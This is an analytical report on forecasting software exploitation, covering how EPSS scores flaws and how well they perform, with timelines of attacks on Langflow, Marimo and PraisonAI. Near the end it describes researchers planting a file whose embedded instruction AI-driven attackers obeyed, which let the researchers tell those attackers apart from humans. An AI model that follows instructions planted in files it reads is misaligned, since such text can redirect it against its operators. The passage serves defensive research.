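The references are the links in the CVE entry. BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's remote-desktop software, has ten references and every property in the formula, so its *L* is 2.98 and its probability of exploitation within a year is 95%. Some vendors have negative points. Google has −0.89, probably because it requests CVE numbers for many of its own flaws, few of which anyone attacks.

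Practitioners told the developers that a one-year forecast didn't help them much in choosing next month's patches, so version 2, released in early 2022, moved to a 30-day horizon. It also replaced the regression with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. Trees can capture combinations of factors that a sum of points misses, for example that exploit code matters more when the flaw is reachable from the internet. However, nobody could calculate a score by hand any more, or score a flaw that has no CVE number.

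Version 3, from March 2023, uses 1,477 variables, more than a thousand of which identify the vendor. Others record the flaw's age in days, its type, the components of its CVSS score and 147 stock phrases from its description, such as "remote attacker". The model also uses the number of references, mentions on Twitter over the past 7, 30 and 90 days, exploit code in three public collections, inclusion in scanning tools, and presence on lists such as CISA's KEV catalogue. The exploit-code variables influence the score most as a group, and the number of references is the most influential single variable.

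According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the March 2025 version added mentions from hundreds of websites, reports from a bug-bounty platform, and sightings of malware and of attacks on individual computers. These additions brought the number of flaws with observed activity to about 12,000 a month. FIRST has published the current version, version 5, since 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scores more than 318,000 CVEs and is better at identifying which published exploit code deserves attention, which is harder now that AI can write plausible exploit code in bulk.

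The EPSS model stays fixed between versions, and only its inputs change from day to day. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Tan and colleagues in which an average of 677 flaws changed score each day, with rises more than three times as common as falls. Sensor sightings of attacks are used to train the model but not to calculate the daily scores, although Hellsten and colleagues, like many others, list them among the data behind EPSS. According to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an attack seen yesterday has no effect on today's score.

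EPSS scores leave out recent sightings of exploitation, partly because the suppliers sell that data and a public score that jumped with each sighting would reveal it. The developers also tried adding recent sightings, but the model relied on them so heavily that it gave very low scores to every flaw without one. A lack of sightings may mean only that no sensor was in place to detect an attack. Because the scores omit this data, FIRST advises that evidence of an actual attack should always override them.

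### Coverage, efficiency and effort

Suppose a catalogue holds 10,000 flaws and attackers will exploit 140 of them in the coming month. A rule flags 500 flaws for urgent repair, including 98 of those 140. Coverage, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of exploited flaws that the rule flags, here 98 of 140, or 70%. Efficiency, which they call precision, is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit, here 98 of 500, or 19.6%. Effort is the share of the catalogue that the rule flags, here 5%. Picking 500 flaws at random would catch about seven of the 140.

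Lowering the threshold raises coverage and effort and usually reduces efficiency. FIRST does not recommend a threshold, because the right one depends on how many repairs an organisation can manage.

The developers test each model on a month of data not used in training. For version 3, they trained the model on data from the year to 31 October 2022, scored every CVE as it stood on 1 December, and counted sightings of exploitation over the next 30 days. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* reports a similar test for October 2023, and Empirical Security repeated the test for version 4.

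| Test | Rule | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | In CISA's KEV catalogue | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| December 2022 | CVSS 9.1 or above | 15% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| December 2022 | EPSS 0.36 or above | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| October 2023 | CVSS 7 or above | 57.4% | 4.0% | 82.2% |
| October 2023 | EPSS 0.1 or above | 2.7% | 65.2% | 63.2% |
| Version 4 launch | CVSS 7 or above | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
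| Version 4 launch | EPSS, at about the same coverage | 6% | 47% | About 75% |

EPSS beats severity by a wide margin in all of these tests, and it required roughly an eighth as many repairs for the same coverage. Its scores were also well calibrated in December 2022, so about one in ten flaws with a score near 10% had an exploitation attempt. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.016. Low Brier scores are easy to get when the event is rare, but giving every flaw the same 4% would have scored about 0.04, so the model added a good deal.

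But these tests cover the entire catalogue, most of which is old. Almost 8,000 flaws drew exploitation attempts in December 2022, while about 200 flaws per half-year reach VulnCheck's catalogue within 31 days of publication. The two counts use different standards, but the gap is so large that new flaws can make up only a small part of the developers' tests. A model could do very well on them by recognising the old flaws that bots attack every month, and still be no use to someone reading an advisory published that morning.

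Scores from different years are not comparable either. The developers summarise accuracy as the area under a curve of efficiency against coverage, where 1 is perfect. Version 3 reached 0.779 in December 2022, against 0.429 for version 2. On data from 4 May 2026, version 5 reached 0.633 and version 4 reached 0.514. The 2026 test was harder because a smaller share of the catalogue was under attack, so a random guess would score about 0.025, compared with about 0.04 in 2022. The suppliers and types of sighting had also changed. Version 5's lower score therefore does not mean that it is worse than version 3. On the same data, version 5 scored 23% higher than version 4. Empirical Security, which made this comparison, also runs the model and offers business customers hourly scores, according to its *EPSS Models*.

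### What outsiders found

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compares four scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Besides CVSS and EPSS, it covers SSVC, a decision tree that ends in an instruction such as "track" or "act", and the Exploitability Index, an academic model that uses the flaw's description. Only five flaws appeared in all four top-100 lists, even though ties made the CVSS and SSVC lists much longer than 100. This disagreement alone is not alarming, since the systems measure different things.

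Koscinski and colleagues also examined the 1,226 flaws then in CISA's KEV catalogue, looking up each flaw's EPSS score on the first of every month from May 2021 until CISA listed it. Only 19.9% reached 0.5 and 8.3% reached 0.9, while 22.4% had no score before the listing. They conclude that EPSS underperforms as a predictor.

The conclusion is too strong, because 0.5 is the wrong threshold for judging EPSS. If 1,000 flaws each have a score of 0.03 and attackers exploit 30 of them, the forecasts are exactly right, yet all 30 have low scores. In the developers' 2019 data, the median score of the flaws that attackers went on to exploit was only 5.7%. The study also doesn't count how many unexploited flaws scored above each threshold, so it cannot show whether EPSS ranked the exploited ones high. Some scores are missing because the study sampled monthly, so a flaw published on the 5th and listed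 on the 20th never appears in a snapshot. Still, anyone who waits for a high score before patching would have had no such warning for four out of five flaws in the catalogue.

*FORGE* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to test exploits, summarises results from two other researchers. Parla found that EPSS scores are often low or missing when severe flaws enter CISA's catalogue, and Gordeychik found the same pattern by following scores over time. The design of EPSS would produce roughly this pattern, because the score takes account of CISA's listing but not the attacks that led to it. Part of the rise in a score therefore comes only after the exploitation is public knowledge.

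*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) is the fairest outside test so far. Martinuz and Ceravolo used archived files to reconstruct what an administrator could have known about each new flaw 30 days after publication. They removed the flaws that CISA had already listed, selected 5% of the rest using CVSS and 5% using EPSS, and checked which of the selected flaws CISA listed in the following 180 days.

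EPSS and CVSS each selected 1,919 of the 38,368 flaws published from mid-March to December 2025. CISA later listed 40 of the 38,368, of which EPSS had caught 16 and CVSS five. A random selection would have caught two on average. The CVSS result depended heavily on how ties were broken, because 3,743 flaws scored 9.8 and only 1,678 of them could be selected. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the earliest published, but even with the best possible tie-break, CVSS would have caught only nine.

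For flaws from the first quarter of 2026, the result reversed. The CVSS list included four of the 11 flaws that CISA later listed, and the EPSS list included three. Breaking the ties differently could have given CVSS between one and five, so the comparison gives almost no information about which system is better. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were on neither the CVSS list nor the EPSS list.

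EPSS had an efficiency of 0.83% in the 2025 test, against 47% in the developers' test of the same version. Most of that difference comes from what each test measured. KEV listings are far rarer than sensor sightings, and Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded old flaws and ones already in the catalogue. Their test is much closer to the problem a forecaster faces with a new flaw, and in it EPSS did several times better than chance but missed more than half of the flaws later added to KEV. Both tests used version 4, since version 5 came too late for either group.

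### Why scores are weak in the first days

Under the 2019 formula, BlueKeep's probability of exploitation would fall from 95% to about 10% if its entry had one reference and nobody had published exploit code. For the same kind of flaw in a product whose maker has no points in the model, the probability would be 0.9%. Adding ten references and some public exploit code would raise it to 19%, although the flaw itself is the same.

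The later models are far more complicated but depend on the same sort of evidence, such as references, posts about the flaw, code published by researchers, and checks added to scanning tools. This evidence builds up over time, and there may be none when the advisory comes out. In the Microsoft study, 142 of the 600 flaws had no EPSS score on 9 July 2024, the day of Microsoft's last monthly release in the sample, presumably because most had only just appeared. Martinuz and Ceravolo found that 17.6% of the 2025 flaws still had no usable CVSS score a month after publication, and EPSS also uses CVSS components as inputs.

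*Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) compared NVD dates with dates in Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code. For most flaws with code in the archive, the code was already public when the flaw entered the NVD. But the data do not show when anyone linked the code to the CVE number, and a model that looks up exploits by CVE number cannot use the code until then. The study also notes that these flaws make prediction models look more accurate than they are, because a simple search would have found them.

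One flaw in Martinuz and Ceravolo's records shows how low an early EPSS score can be and how much rescoring can help. It appeared on 19 December 2025, and its score rose from 0.035 after seven days to 0.638 after 30 days, seven weeks before CISA listed it on 11 March 2026. An administrator who checked only in the first week might have moved on. For a new flaw, the rank is more informative than the score, and 0.035 already put this one in the top 5% of flaws at that age.

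For many flaws, a month is too long to wait. Of the 2025 flaws that CISA listed within about six months of publication, 70 were in the catalogue by the end of the seventh day and 92 by day 30. The 5% of flaws that EPSS chose on day seven included 23 of the 60 that CISA listed later, but it was too late to predict the first 70. A forecast would be most useful for the fastest cases, but EPSS has little information about them beyond the vendor, the type of flaw and the wording of the description. This is a particular problem for new kinds of software from little-known makers, including AI tools.

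### CERT/CC's objections and the developers' replies

In June 2022 Jonathan Spring, then at CERT/CC, argued in a blog post that readers should probably not rely on EPSS yet. He objected that outsiders could not inspect the model or its data, and that the scores depended on a vulnerability having a CVE number and on what a few suppliers' sensors detected. He also noted that EPSS gives the probability of an attack on anyone, anywhere, rather than on the reader's organisation.

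The developers of EPSS concede most of the facts behind criticism of it. FIRST says in its FAQ that it does not share the data, model or code because commercial suppliers asked it not to and because it puts accuracy ahead of transparency. Jacobs and colleagues accept that the sensors miss attacks without a detection pattern and cannot separate researchers' probes from criminals' attacks, but they think it plausible that the data represent mass exploitation on the internet. FIRST describes EPSS as a measure of threat that leaves out a particular organisation's defences and the damage an attack would do, so it should be one input among several.

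The secrecy matters less than it did in 2022, because FIRST archives each day's scores and anyone can check them against later events, as Martinuz and Ceravolo did. The sensor problem remains, and outsiders cannot tell whether a low score means that attackers are uninterested or that the suppliers have no pattern for detecting that kind of attack. FIRST planned to retrain the model at least twice a year, but the archived files show a single model in use from March 2025 until version 5 replaced it in June 2026.

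### LEV and the academic predictors

Spring later worked with Peter Mell on a NIST paper that proposed a companion metric in May 2025. Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) estimates the chance that attackers have already exploited a flaw at some point since its first EPSS score. It splits the flaw's history into 30-day windows and multiplies together the chances of escaping attack in each:

*LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − w₁e₁) × (1 − w₂e₂) × … × (1 − wₙeₙ)*

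Here *eᵢ* is the EPSS score at the start of window *i*. The weight *wᵢ* is 1 for a complete window and the elapsed fraction for the current one. For a flaw that scored 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 at the start of successive windows and is halfway through the third, LEV is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 12%.

LEV could help show which flaws are missing from a KEV catalogue, and it needs only the public scores. However, its multiplication treats each month as independent. Suppose 100 flaws each have a constant score of 0.01, and bots attack one of them every month while nobody attacks the other 99. The monthly scores are perfectly calibrated, but after a year 1% of the flaws have been exploited, while the formula gives each flaw an 11% probability. NIST presents LEV as a lower bound, but it can be much too high when attacks persist on the same few flaws, as they often do. Hellsten and colleagues use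 the same multiplication to extend one EPSS score over a year, and call their assumption of a constant score naive.

Academic work on predicting exploits predates EPSS. *A Survey on Data-driven Software Vulnerability Assessment and Prioritization* (2021) traces it to two papers. In 2010, Bozorgi and colleagues used vulnerability descriptions to predict whether an exploit would exist. In 2015, Sabottke and colleagues used Twitter. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) reports that they showed Twitter discussion could point to real-world exploits before the usual threat reports did.

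In *Expected Exploitability*, Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021) predicted a narrower outcome, whether anyone will develop a working exploit rather than code that only crashes the program. Earlier models considered only whether code had been published. Suciu and colleagues analysed the code itself, because complicated code suggests that the full exploit will be hard to build. On 103,137 flaws, their model's precision a month after disclosure was 86%, compared with 49% for existing measures, and it came close to its best performance after only ten days.

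Suciu and colleagues also corrected for a form of right truncation, in which a flaw whose exploit appears after data collection ends is mislabeled "not exploitable" in the training set. With the correction, accuracy barely fell even when evidence of about 20% of the exploits was missing. They deliberately leave out what attackers choose to do with a working exploit, so their model does not predict attacks. It would help most in the second week of a flaw's life, which is later than the fastest attacks.

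Shimizu and Hashimoto combine EPSS with other public signals. Their rule selects flaws that have a CVSS score of at least 7 and either appear in CISA's KEV catalogue or have an EPSS score of at least 0.088. On 28,377 flaws, the rule covered 85.6% of those that security firms had reported as exploited, with about 95% less urgent work than a rule based on CVSS. However, they took the KEV catalogue and EPSS scores from a single date, so for older flaws the rule may have used information that was not available at disclosure.

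### When attackers can read the scores

EPSS scores are public, so attackers can look up which flaws defenders will fix last. The developers raised this concern in 2019 and 2023. In 2023 they wrote that attackers might start to favour low-scoring flaws, but that they knew of no evidence of this.

In the earlier example of 10,000 flaws, suppose every defender repairs the 500 flaws the model flags, and attackers respond by replacing half of the 98 flagged flaws they would have exploited with flaws outside the list. They still exploit 140 in total. Coverage drops from 70% to 35% and efficiency from 19.6% to 9.8%, with no change in the model. Retraining would recover some of the loss, but only if the new targets had something in common and the sensors could detect the attacks.

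There is good reason to doubt that attackers would switch to low-scoring flaws on that scale. A high score reflects properties that make a flaw profitable, such as remote access to a popular product and existing exploit code, and an attacker who avoids high scores gives those up. In research by Kenna Security and Cyentia that Jacobs and colleagues cite, the typical company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws in a month, so a flagged flaw often remains usable for weeks. Attackers can probably respond more easily by attacking it sooner than by finding an obscure one. This argument gets weaker if AI makes writing a new exploit nearly effortless.

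The performance of EPSS version 3 is some evidence that attackers were not avoiding high-scoring vulnerabilities in large numbers. Its developers report that its accuracy fell only slightly in the two years after March 2023, while many security products were adopting the scores. The model was not retrained during that time, so its accuracy should have fallen faster if many attackers had been choosing vulnerabilities with low scores. However, the developers were evaluating their own product, and their test would miss attackers who also evaded the sensors.

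Attackers could also tamper with the inputs by flooding social media with posts about a harmless flaw, or publishing worthless code under its CVE number, so that defenders waste effort on it. Jacobs and colleagues had seen no such attack by 2023 and argue that drawing on many separate sources limits the effect of any one fake. Hiding a dangerous flaw is harder, because an attacker cannot remove other people's references and code. The attacker can only keep an exploit private and use it sparingly, which EPSS was never able to predict.

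## Langflow: several flaws in one agent builder

Attackers have exploited more than a dozen flaws in Langflow, an open-source agent builder now owned by IBM. The wait for a first attack has ranged from under a day to at least seven months. Comparing these waits within one program is cleaner than comparing them across products, which may differ in popularity and exposure as much as their flaws do.

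*Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity) reports that VulnCheck's catalogue held 12 exploited Langflow flaws by 11 August 2026, 11 of them added that year. The table covers seven of these, plus CVE-2026-0768, which attackers began exploiting at the end of August. Where nobody published the date of the first attack, the table gives the day VulnCheck listed the flaw, marked "by" because it is the latest possible date. A dash means the sources don't give the date. The last column shows CISA's list as of about the end of August.

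| Flaw and its effect | Fix | Advisory | CVE entry | Public exploit code | First observed attack | CISA listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248, runs code | Version 1.3.0, by 9 April 2025 | 9 April 2025 (finder's post) | 7 April 2025 | By 9 April 2025 | By 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291, runs code | December 2025 | — | — | — | By 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-21445, exposes conversations | Version 1.7.1 | 2 January 2026 | 2 January 2026 | By 4 January 2026 | 9 April 2026 | None |
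| CVE-2026-33017, runs code | 14 April 2026 | 16 March 2026 | 20 March 2026 | In the advisory | 18 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33497, reads files | Version 1.7.1, before the advisory | 20 March 2026 | — | In the advisory | By 11 August 2026 | None |
| CVE-2026-5027, writes files | 14 April 2026 (disputed) | 27 March 2026 | — | — | 20 May 2026 | None |
| CVE-2026-0769, runs code | — | — | — | By October 2026 | 23 June 2026 | None |
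| CVE-2026-0768, runs code | None confirmed | January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | None known before the attacks | 29 August 2026 | None |

The CVE entry for the 2025 flaw came out on 7 April (GCVE, *CVE-2025-3248*, 2025). Two days later the flaw's finder, Sunkavally, published full details in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (2025) because somebody else had already released exploit code. VulnCheck listed the flaw on 12 April.

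The fix for CVE-2026-5027 is harder to date. Tenable, the security firm that found the flaw, tried to contact the maintainers three times in January and February and then went public. The Stack reports that version 1.9.0, released on 14 April, fixed the flaw, but The Hacker News (2026) still described it as unpatched in June. The Stack also reports that the maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix it, which is inconsistent with a January report and an April release.

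### The March 2026 flaw

CVE-2026-33017 affects a feature that is meant to work without a login. The owner of a Langflow server can make an agent public so that visitors can run it, but the server also ran code that visitors supplied. The person who found the flaw explains on HackerNoon that requiring a login would have broken the feature, so the maintainers had to stop accepting visitors' code instead. With Langflow's default settings, a stranger needed only network access to the server to exploit the flaw.

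The maintainers published the advisory in the project's own repository on 16 March, according to GitHub's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026). It reached GitHub's central advisory database at 20:05 UTC on 17 March, and the security firm Sysdig measures from that time. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) puts the first exploitation attempt at 16:04 on 18 March, 19 hours and 59 minutes later. The gap was 40 to 64 hours if measured from the repository advisory.

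GitHub reserved the CVE number on 17 March (Lutra Security, *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint*, 2026), but the entry in OSV (2026), a public vulnerability database, dates from 04:52 on 20 March, about 37 hours after the first attempt. Zero Day Clock counts from the CVE entry, so it would record a zero-day, the error Brian Martin complained about.

Within hours of the advisory, Sysdig's researchers deployed decoy servers running real, vulnerable copies of Langflow across several cloud providers and regions. Sysdig did not report how many decoys it used or when they went live. It would have missed any attack on a Langflow server before then, so 20 hours is an upper limit on how long the first attacker took.

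Over 48 hours Sysdig recorded exploit attempts from six internet addresses. Requests from the first four ran the same harmless command on the decoys and returned the result, which confirmed that the flaw worked. They were apparently sent with nuclei, a common scanning tool, using a private template (a small file that tells the tool how to test for one flaw). These requests ran code on somebody else's server, so Sysdig had good reason to count them as exploitation. But a researcher surveying the internet could have sent the same requests, and CISA does not count security research as exploitation.

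The actions from the two remaining addresses were more clearly attacks. From about the 21st hour, one of them listed files, read the server's list of user accounts and tried to install a second program from a machine the attackers had prepared. At 20:55, about 25 hours after Sysdig starts counting, the other began copying the server's environment variables, where Langflow installations usually keep database passwords, cloud credentials and keys for model providers. It also searched for configuration files and databases. An analyst who ignored the first four addresses would still date the first attack to about a day after the advisory.

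Sysdig thinks one operator probably controlled the first four addresses. The other two sent stolen data to the same server, so they probably shared an operator too, although two attackers might have used the same toolkit. The evidence for exploitation within a day may therefore come from two operators, both attacking decoys. Sysdig writes in its subtitle that attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines", which overstates its findings because the pipelines were its own.

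The report also states that no public exploit code existed at the time. Sysdig means that no separate exploit repository had appeared on GitHub, which may well be true. But the advisory, as reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), contains a complete working demonstration that its author had run successfully six times out of six. Attackers could copy this code and change what it did, so they did not need to work out an exploit from a verbal description, as Sysdig suggests they did. The case is good evidence of how fast attackers reuse published code, but rather weak evidence that they can now build exploits from prose within a day.

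Defenders had no patch to install, because the advisory gave no fixed version and 1.8.1, the latest release it covered, was vulnerable. Some public sources then implied that 1.8.2 contained the fix, but researchers at the software firm JFrog tested that version on 26 March and found it still exploitable, according to Penligent. Version 1.9.0 fixed the flaw on 14 April, 27 days after the first exploitation attempt. VulnCheck had listed the flaw on 19 March, the day Sysdig published its report, and CISA listed it on 25 March.

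### Three flaws from the same eleven days

Two more Langflow flaws became public shortly after that one, CVE-2026-33497 on 20 March and CVE-2026-5027 on 27 March. The number of Langflow servers on the internet and criminals' interest in them can hardly have changed in eleven days. Yet the first recorded attacks came about a day after disclosure for the earliest flaw, almost five months after for CVE-2026-33497 and eight weeks after for CVE-2026-5027.

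Login requirements do not explain the difference, because all eight flaws in the table can be exploited without a password under default settings. CVE-2026-5027 nominally requires a login, but SecurityWeek quotes VulnCheck's finding that Langflow logs visitors in automatically by default. A login requirement may still affect whether attackers exploit a flaw at all, but a list of only exploited flaws cannot show that.

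The detail in an advisory explains some of the variation in how fast attackers exploited these flaws. The advisories for CVE-2026-33017 and CVE-2026-33497 both included a working demonstration, but attackers seem to have ignored the second flaw for months. Exploit code for CVE-2026-21445 was online within two days, but the first observed attack came after 97 days. Attackers also exploited a flaw without public code. When attacks on CVE-2026-0768 began, a VulnCheck executive said the firm knew of no public exploit code, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*.

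A flaw's effect seems to matter at least as much. CVE-2026-33017 and the 2025 flaw both let a stranger run any program on the server immediately. CVE-2026-21445 only lets a stranger read users' conversations and transaction histories and delete messages. CVE-2026-33497 is serious because it can expose the key that signs Langflow's login tokens, but an attacker still has to forge a token and log in with it. It also affects only releases before 1.7.1, whereas CVE-2026-33017 worked on every release available when it became public. CVE-2026-0768 lets attackers run code, but SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* gives 1.4.2 as the last affected release, which was already old by January 2026.

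Both fast cases combined immediate code execution with public exploit code, while the slow cases with reasonably full records lacked one or the other. This pattern is a sensible rule of thumb for forecasters, but it rests on only two fast cases and was easy to find once the outcomes were known.

Another explanation is that the dates partly reflect when somebody started looking for attacks. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) states that the advisory came five months before the attacks and that little happened until a public nuclei template appeared on 13 July. But CrowdSec, which pools attack reports from its users' machines, had no detection rule for this flaw until 3 August. It saw the first matching request on 19 August, after VulnCheck had listed the flaw on 11 August. CrowdSec's *Langflow Authentication Bypas Moves From Disclosure to Live Exploitations* gives a similar sequence for CVE-2026-21445,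 with a template on 30 March, a detection rule on 1 April and a first attack on 9 April.

Counting from the day each observer started watching gives a very different picture.

| Flaw | Disclosure to first attack seen by this observer | Start of watching to first attack |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 (Sysdig's decoys) | 20 hours | Under 20 hours |
| CVE-2026-5027 (a VulnCheck decoy) | 54 days | 8 days |
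| CVE-2026-21445 (CrowdSec's rule) | 97 days | 8 days |
| CVE-2026-33497 (CrowdSec's rule) | 152 days | 16 days |

The order barely changes, but the range shrinks from months to about two weeks. The true intervals probably fall between the two columns. If attackers had been using CVE-2026-33497 heavily since March, CrowdSec probably would not have taken 16 days to record its first match, but there could have been occasional attacks in April or May. Sysdig put up decoys for CVE-2026-33017 within hours, but nobody is known to have done that for the slower flaws, so their intervals are loose upper limits.

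### Exposure and earlier attention

Exposure and past attacks better explain why 2026 was so much worse for Langflow than 2025. Recorded Future's *Langflow* counted 1,050 reachable installations when attackers were using the 2025 flaw, and SecurityWeek reported about 7,000 in June 2026. The two counts may use different methods, and a reachable server is not necessarily vulnerable. Reiter and colleagues found only hundreds of servers that were both active and vulnerable. Sysdig inferred a large number of exposed servers from Langflow's 145,000 GitHub stars, which is weaker evidence because developers can star a project without running it.

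Attackers exploited the 2025 flaw within days without needing any earlier interest in Langflow. Once they had learned the product, they kept coming back with both old and new methods. Reiter and colleagues describe an intruder who entered a VulnCheck decoy on 22 April 2026 through the 2025 flaw, by then a year old. The intruder started mining cryptocurrency on 29 May and used CVE-2026-0769 on the same machine on 23 June, after two months of access. VulnCheck listed CVE-2026-0769 the next day. If this was the evidence behind the listing, the flaw's first recorded exploitation gave the attacker little they did not already have.

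Reiter and colleagues report more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three flaws on VulnCheck's decoys: CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027. SecurityWeek's article on CVE-2026-0768 repeats the figure without mentioning decoys, which makes it sound like 15,000 break-ins. The Stack does report that attackers breached real Langflow servers through two other flaws, CVE-2026-33017 and CVE-2025-34291.

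New flaws also tend to turn up in functions that attackers already know. CVE-2026-0768 is in the same code-checking function as the 2025 flaw, so a sensor may not be able to tell which of the two an attacker is trying to exploit. That could make records of exploitation less accurate. A researcher reported CVE-2026-0768 in July 2025 through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws and passes them to vendors. The programme disclosed it in January 2026, when no fix was available. Attacks began on 29 August, according to Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys*, and the intruders looked for cloud and model-provider keys. Langflow released stricter code checks on 1 September but has not confirmed that they fix the flaw.

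Ferris (2026), in *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow*, reports that by 24 October the attack toolkit Metasploit had six new modules for Langflow, including one for a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. That flaw affects the same public-agent function as CVE-2026-33017 and was still present in version 1.9.3, which came out after the April fix. Ferris also mentions more than 1,400 recorded attacks since 19 September on another critical flaw, CVE-2026-105740. Four days after the Metasploit report, IBM announced two further flaws, both rated 9.8, that attackers can exploit without an account. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, notes that only version 1.13.0 protects against them.

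### What CISA's list does to the intervals

VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on CVE-2026-5027 in May and CVE-2026-0769 in June, and CrowdSec had seen attacks on CVE-2026-21445 since April. CISA had listed none of the three by mid-2026. At the end of June, VulnCheck's catalogue had eight exploited Langflow flaws and CISA's had three. CISA added three more in July and August, so by the end of August its catalogue had six of the 12 flaws in VulnCheck's.

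Lack of federal relevance can keep a flaw out of CISA's catalog, but it is unlikely to be the reason here, because CISA had already accepted six flaws in Langflow. A missing fix can't explain the absence of CVE-2026-21445 or CVE-2026-33497 either, since both had fixes before the attacks. CISA may not have seen the evidence of exploitation, or may not have found it sufficient.

CISA listed six of the flaws, between 0 and 157 days after VulnCheck did, with a median of 17 days. CVE-2025-34291 took 118 days. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), a government alert from 29 May, described that flaw as "now under active exploitation" four months after VulnCheck had listed it. VulnCheck's listings can also lag behind exploitation. An attacker broke into its decoy machine through CVE-2026-5027 on 20 May, but the firm listed the flaw only on 8 June, the day its engineers investigated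 the machine.

These gaps distort an interval computed from CISA's list in two opposite ways. Seven of the eight flaws in the first table have at least an approximate disclosure date, and their median wait until the first observed attack is 54 days. CISA had listed three of the seven, and their median wait from disclosure to listing is 28 days. Using the listing date makes each listed flaw seem to have been exploited later than it was, for example after eight days instead of one for CVE-2026-33017. But the median is still too short, because the four unlisted flaws had the longest waits.

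The medians mean little with so few flaws, and in another product the late listings could easily outweigh the missing cases. An analyst who has only CISA's list cannot tell which error is larger. The effect on *p* is more predictable, because a forecaster who treats CISA's list as the record of exploitation would miss at least half of the Langflow flaws that attackers are known to have used.

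## Marimo and PraisonAI: attack attempts within hours of an advisory

Sysdig reported two delays in 2026 that were shorter than Langflow's 20 hours. In April, its researchers recorded an attack on Marimo, a Python notebook popular with data scientists, less than ten hours after the advisory. In May, they recorded a scan for a flaw in PraisonAI, a framework for running teams of AI agents, in under four hours. The two events were very different, and the PraisonAI time was measured from a late starting point.

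### An intruder in a Marimo decoy

A Marimo notebook includes a terminal, a window where the owner types commands for the server to run. Marimo checked logins on its other live connections but not on the terminal's (CVE-2026-39987). Anyone who could reach an editable notebook could open the terminal and run commands on the server, even if the owner had set up a login.

According to Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026), the Marimo advisory came out on GitHub at 21:50 UTC on 8 April, and the first attacker reached a decoy at 07:31 the next morning, 9 hours and 41 minutes later. The attacker ran a short script to confirm that the flaw worked, disconnected after nine seconds, and came back two minutes later to look around by hand. In a third session, starting at 07:43, the attacker opened a configuration file and copied fake cloud keys and other fake secrets that the researchers had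 planted, then returned an hour later and read the file again. Sysdig concludes from the timing and the steps that a person was at the keyboard.

This is better evidence of an attack than the first Langflow requests, because the intruder immediately sought credentials. But it involved only one attacker, on a decoy. Another 125 IP addresses scanned the decoys in the first 12 hours without using the flaw. Sysdig writes that the attacker was harvesting credentials "from exposed instances", but its timeline doesn't support that.

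Sysdig also states that no public exploit code existed and that the attacker built an exploit from the advisory's description. However, the copy of the advisory in GCVE's *GHSA-2679-6MX9-H9XC* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry, includes a short working demonstration. Someone edited the advisory about 12 hours after the first attack, but the demonstration is unlikely to have been added then, because it is also in Averlon's *GHSA-2679-6mx9-h9xc*, which appears to reproduce an older wording. As with Langflow, the attacker could probably have copied the code from the advisory.

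The advisory also understated which versions were vulnerable. It listed versions up to 0.20.4, while the marimo team's own notice lists versions up to 0.22.5. Raj, Kennedy and Staicu (2026) of the security firm Endor Labs point out in *Root in One Request* that GitHub's machine-readable version range is now correct but the text is not. An administrator on 0.22 who read only the text would have had good reason to do nothing.

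### Who else attacked Marimo, and whom

More attackers arrived over the following days. *CVE-2026-39987 update* (Clark, 2026) reports 662 exploitation events from about a dozen addresses between 11 and 14 April. One intruder installed a remote-control program disguised as a tool for managing AI agents. Two others took fake database passwords from the notebook and used them to log in to decoy databases. By then Sysdig had published its first report and added more decoys, so we can't tell from these numbers how quickly interest grew.

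People were still attacking the flaw in September. *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an intruder who got from a notebook to a gateway machine for an internal network in eight seconds. The researchers had planted a file with an instruction that language models tend to obey, and every AI-driven attacker they had profiled on this flaw had obeyed it. This intruder read the file twice and did not, so they concluded that it was a person. The eight seconds covers only the final run of scripts that the intruder had spent about four hours writing and debugging. The flaw had already been public for five months, so the figure doesn't measure time to exploit.

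None of these reports names a real victim. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on 23 April, but that may not be independent confirmation. CISA's note on the CVE entry links to only one outside report, Sysdig's, according to GCVE (2026). Under CISA's definitions, a successful attack on a decoy is enough for a listing.

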